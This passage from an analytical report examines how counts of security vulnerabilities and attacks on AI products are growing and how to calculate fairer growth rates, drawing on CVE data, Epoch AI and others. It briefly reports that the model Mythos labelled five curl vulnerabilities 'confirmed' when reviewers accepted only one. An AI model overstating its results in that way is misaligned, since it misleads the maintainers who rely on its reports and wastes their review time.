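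The low figures are a minimum because they count only flaws that someone has publicly linked to AI. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost all security reports now involve AI to some degree, but that the people who submit them rarely name the tool they used. Bressers's estimate is plausible, but this missing information makes it hard to check.

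AI can also inflate a count of reports by producing ones that reviewers reject. Garrity describes how Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, of which Stenberg's team accepted only one.

#### Growth before and after April

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fits exponential growth to the number of records published each month since 2017, allowing the rate to change at particular dates. The fitted growth rate rose in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Of the 100 organisations that published the most records, only 24 had a measurable acceleration in the previous 18 months.

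That doesn't rule out a large effect from AI, because a few big publishers can raise the total on their own. The analysis also seems to predate the highest monthly totals. Empirical Security acknowledges that exponential growth can't continue forever and that monthly data don't suit some organisations, such as Oracle, which publishes roughly every quarter.

Epoch AI (2026) counted only high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 well-known organisations. The organisations published about 1,550 records of such flaws in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April was about 490, so July's total was about five times as high.

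Epoch AI's sample provides a check on Gamblin's explanation because it leaves out VulnCheck and includes GitHub only for GitHub's own products. The rise in that sample therefore can't be due to the two organizations' efforts to fill gaps in the CVE list. The two analyses mostly cover different months. Record-keeping may well have been the largest cause of the rise in Gamblin's data, which end on 30 April. Epoch AI's increase came later, and AI probably contributed much more to it. Epoch AI adds that people may also have become more interested in looking for bugs, which would raise the count even without better tools.

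At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, some participants who handle reports said they were getting at least ten times as many, while a minority had noticed no meaningful change. Some thought AI had made reports worse, and others thought reports had recently improved.

Ben Edwards of Empirical Security pointed out at the forum that a person still has to review a flaw before it becomes a CVE record, and many participants described large backlogs. The number of published records can therefore depend on how many people are available to review flaws. According to Help Net Security, falls in the count often mean that people were ill or on holiday. If reviewers clear a backlog in 2027, the number of records could keep rising even after researchers start finding fewer flaws.

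#### Are attackers using more flaws?

Counts of exploited flaws depend less on how many researchers are searching, but sources also disagree about how fast these counts are growing. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which summarises FIRST's June update, reports that the number of flaws with confirmed or likely exploitation remained largely flat. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 212, a rise of 67%.

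VulnCheck reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. At a constant share, twice as many recorded flaws means twice as many exploited ones. FIRST's finding covers only the early months, which may partly explain the disagreement. None of these figures is specific to AI systems.

### How to calculate a fairer growth rate

#### Recode the earlier years

A publisher that changes its definition should also apply the new one to earlier years. Otherwise, readers can only roughly correct the growth rate. For example, counting only AI flaws that involved APIs reduces Wallarm's 398% rise in 2025 to about 81% (from about 434 flaws to 786), which may still be too high.

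Recoding every year under a new rule can take a long time, but coders can usually recode one year. Suppose the old rule finds 400 attacks in 2025, and the new rule finds 600 in 2025 and 750 in 2026. Growth from 2025 to 2026 is 25% under the new rule. Comparing the old total for 2025 with the new total for 2026 would give 88%.

Coders should also take both totals from the same source. For January 2026, Google counted 5,045 disclosures, while Gamblin counted 4,283 records. Google's August count was 113% higher than its own January count, but 151% higher than Gamblin's.

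#### Divide the total by reporters and products

The number of accepted reports equals the number of reporters times the average number of reports each one submits times the share the vendor accepts. Publishing all three shows which of them changed.

| | First year | Second year | Change | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | 100 | 200 | × 2 | +0.69 |
| Reports per reporter | 5 | 6 | × 1.2 | +0.18 |
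| Share accepted | 40% | 30% | × 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Accepted reports | 200 | 360 | × 1.8 | +0.59 |

In this invented example, accepted reports rose by 80%. The extra reporters alone would have doubled the total. Each reporter also sent slightly more reports, but the vendor rejected a larger share of them, so the number of accepted reports per reporter fell from 2 to 1.8.

The same calculation works for products. If the number of known attacks doubles because researchers tested twice as many assistants, the average assistant has as many known attacks as before. People who use more AI products still face more known attacks in total, so the total and the average per assistant are both worth publishing.

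#### Show the result without sudden bursts

Coders can recalculate growth without any product or reporter that supplied a large share of the added cases. They should define "large" before looking at the results, for example as 10% of the added cases, and remove the same product or reporter from both years. For Kaspersky's figures, they would then report a tenfold increase overall and an almost eightfold increase without OpenClaw.

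The adjusted figure should appear next to the original, not replace it. OpenClaw's flaws affected real users, and removing only the fastest-growing products will always make growth look slower. Sharp falls should be adjusted for in the same way. Patchstack, which publishes flaws in WordPress plugins, issued 43% fewer records in early 2026 than a year earlier, and this drop hid some of the growth elsewhere.

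Bursts of publication are especially likely to distort monthly data. On 25 March 2026, organisations published 619 CVE records, including 248 from Patchstack, 116 from Linux and 87 from Apple. A monthly count of AI attacks may include only a few dozen cases, so one batch could double it.

#### Allow for late records

Past totals often change as organisations add or correct entries. In its first analysis, Epoch AI (2026) found that June's total of severe flaws was more than 3.5 times the previous monthly high of about 440. After later revisions raised that earlier high to 490, the ratio was about 3.2.

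The simplest solution is to compare totals counted equally long after each year ends. Suppose coders find 500 attacks for 2025 in January 2026, and late reports raise that total to 555 over the following year. In January 2027, they find 600 attacks for 2026. Comparing 600 with 555 gives growth of 8%, but the 2026 total does not yet include late reports. Comparing 600 with the original 500 gives 20%, which is a fair comparison if the search was equally thorough both times.

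Zero Day Clock compares each unfinished year with the same period in earlier years, so that eight months of 2026 are not compared with all of 2025.

Late records cause a different problem if they describe old discoveries. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) and Gamblin both plot records by publication date, so a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2023 can add to the total for 2026. The codebook's dating rule prevents this.

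#### Give an interval

Even if nothing changes, the number of attacks found each year will vary by chance. If cases arrive independently, an approximate 95% interval for the growth factor is:

interval = (later ÷ earlier) × e^(± 1.96 × √(1 ÷ earlier + 1 ÷ later))

This gives growth of 26% to 44% for TrendAI's rise from 1,583 to 2,130, and 711% to 1,462% for Wallarm's rise from 39 to 439. Wallarm's interval is much wider because its starting number is so small.

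Both intervals are too narrow, because records arrive in batches. In early 2026 the CVE list gained an average of 1,085 records a week, with a standard deviation of 346. If records had arrived independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation would have been about 33. Some of the extra variation came from growth during those months, but much came from batches. The formula also can't account for changes in definitions or search effort, whose effects are often larger than chance variation.

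### The claim that attacks double every year

In *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?* (August 2023), Dash wrote that a recent OpenAI report had found that the number of adversarial attacks on machine learning models was doubling every year. The article appeared on the website of Bosch AIShield, which sells protection for AI systems. The article doesn't give the report's title, date or yearly totals, so readers can't trace the claim from it.

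It is also unclear what doubled. The article says that the attacks were most common in image classification and object detection, which were then the main subjects of academic research. The figure could therefore refer to papers or laboratory experiments instead of attacks on products in use.

Other counts from the period don't match a yearly doubling. Adversa's count of AI security papers roughly tripled each year from 2016 to 2019. TrendAI's count of AI-related records rose just under fourfold, from 178 in 2018 to 692 in 2023, while yearly doubling would have meant a 32-fold increase. Neither count disproves the claim, because one counts papers and the other counts software flaws. But until someone identifies the OpenAI report and what it counted, the claim shouldn't appear in a chart or serve as a starting point for a forecast.
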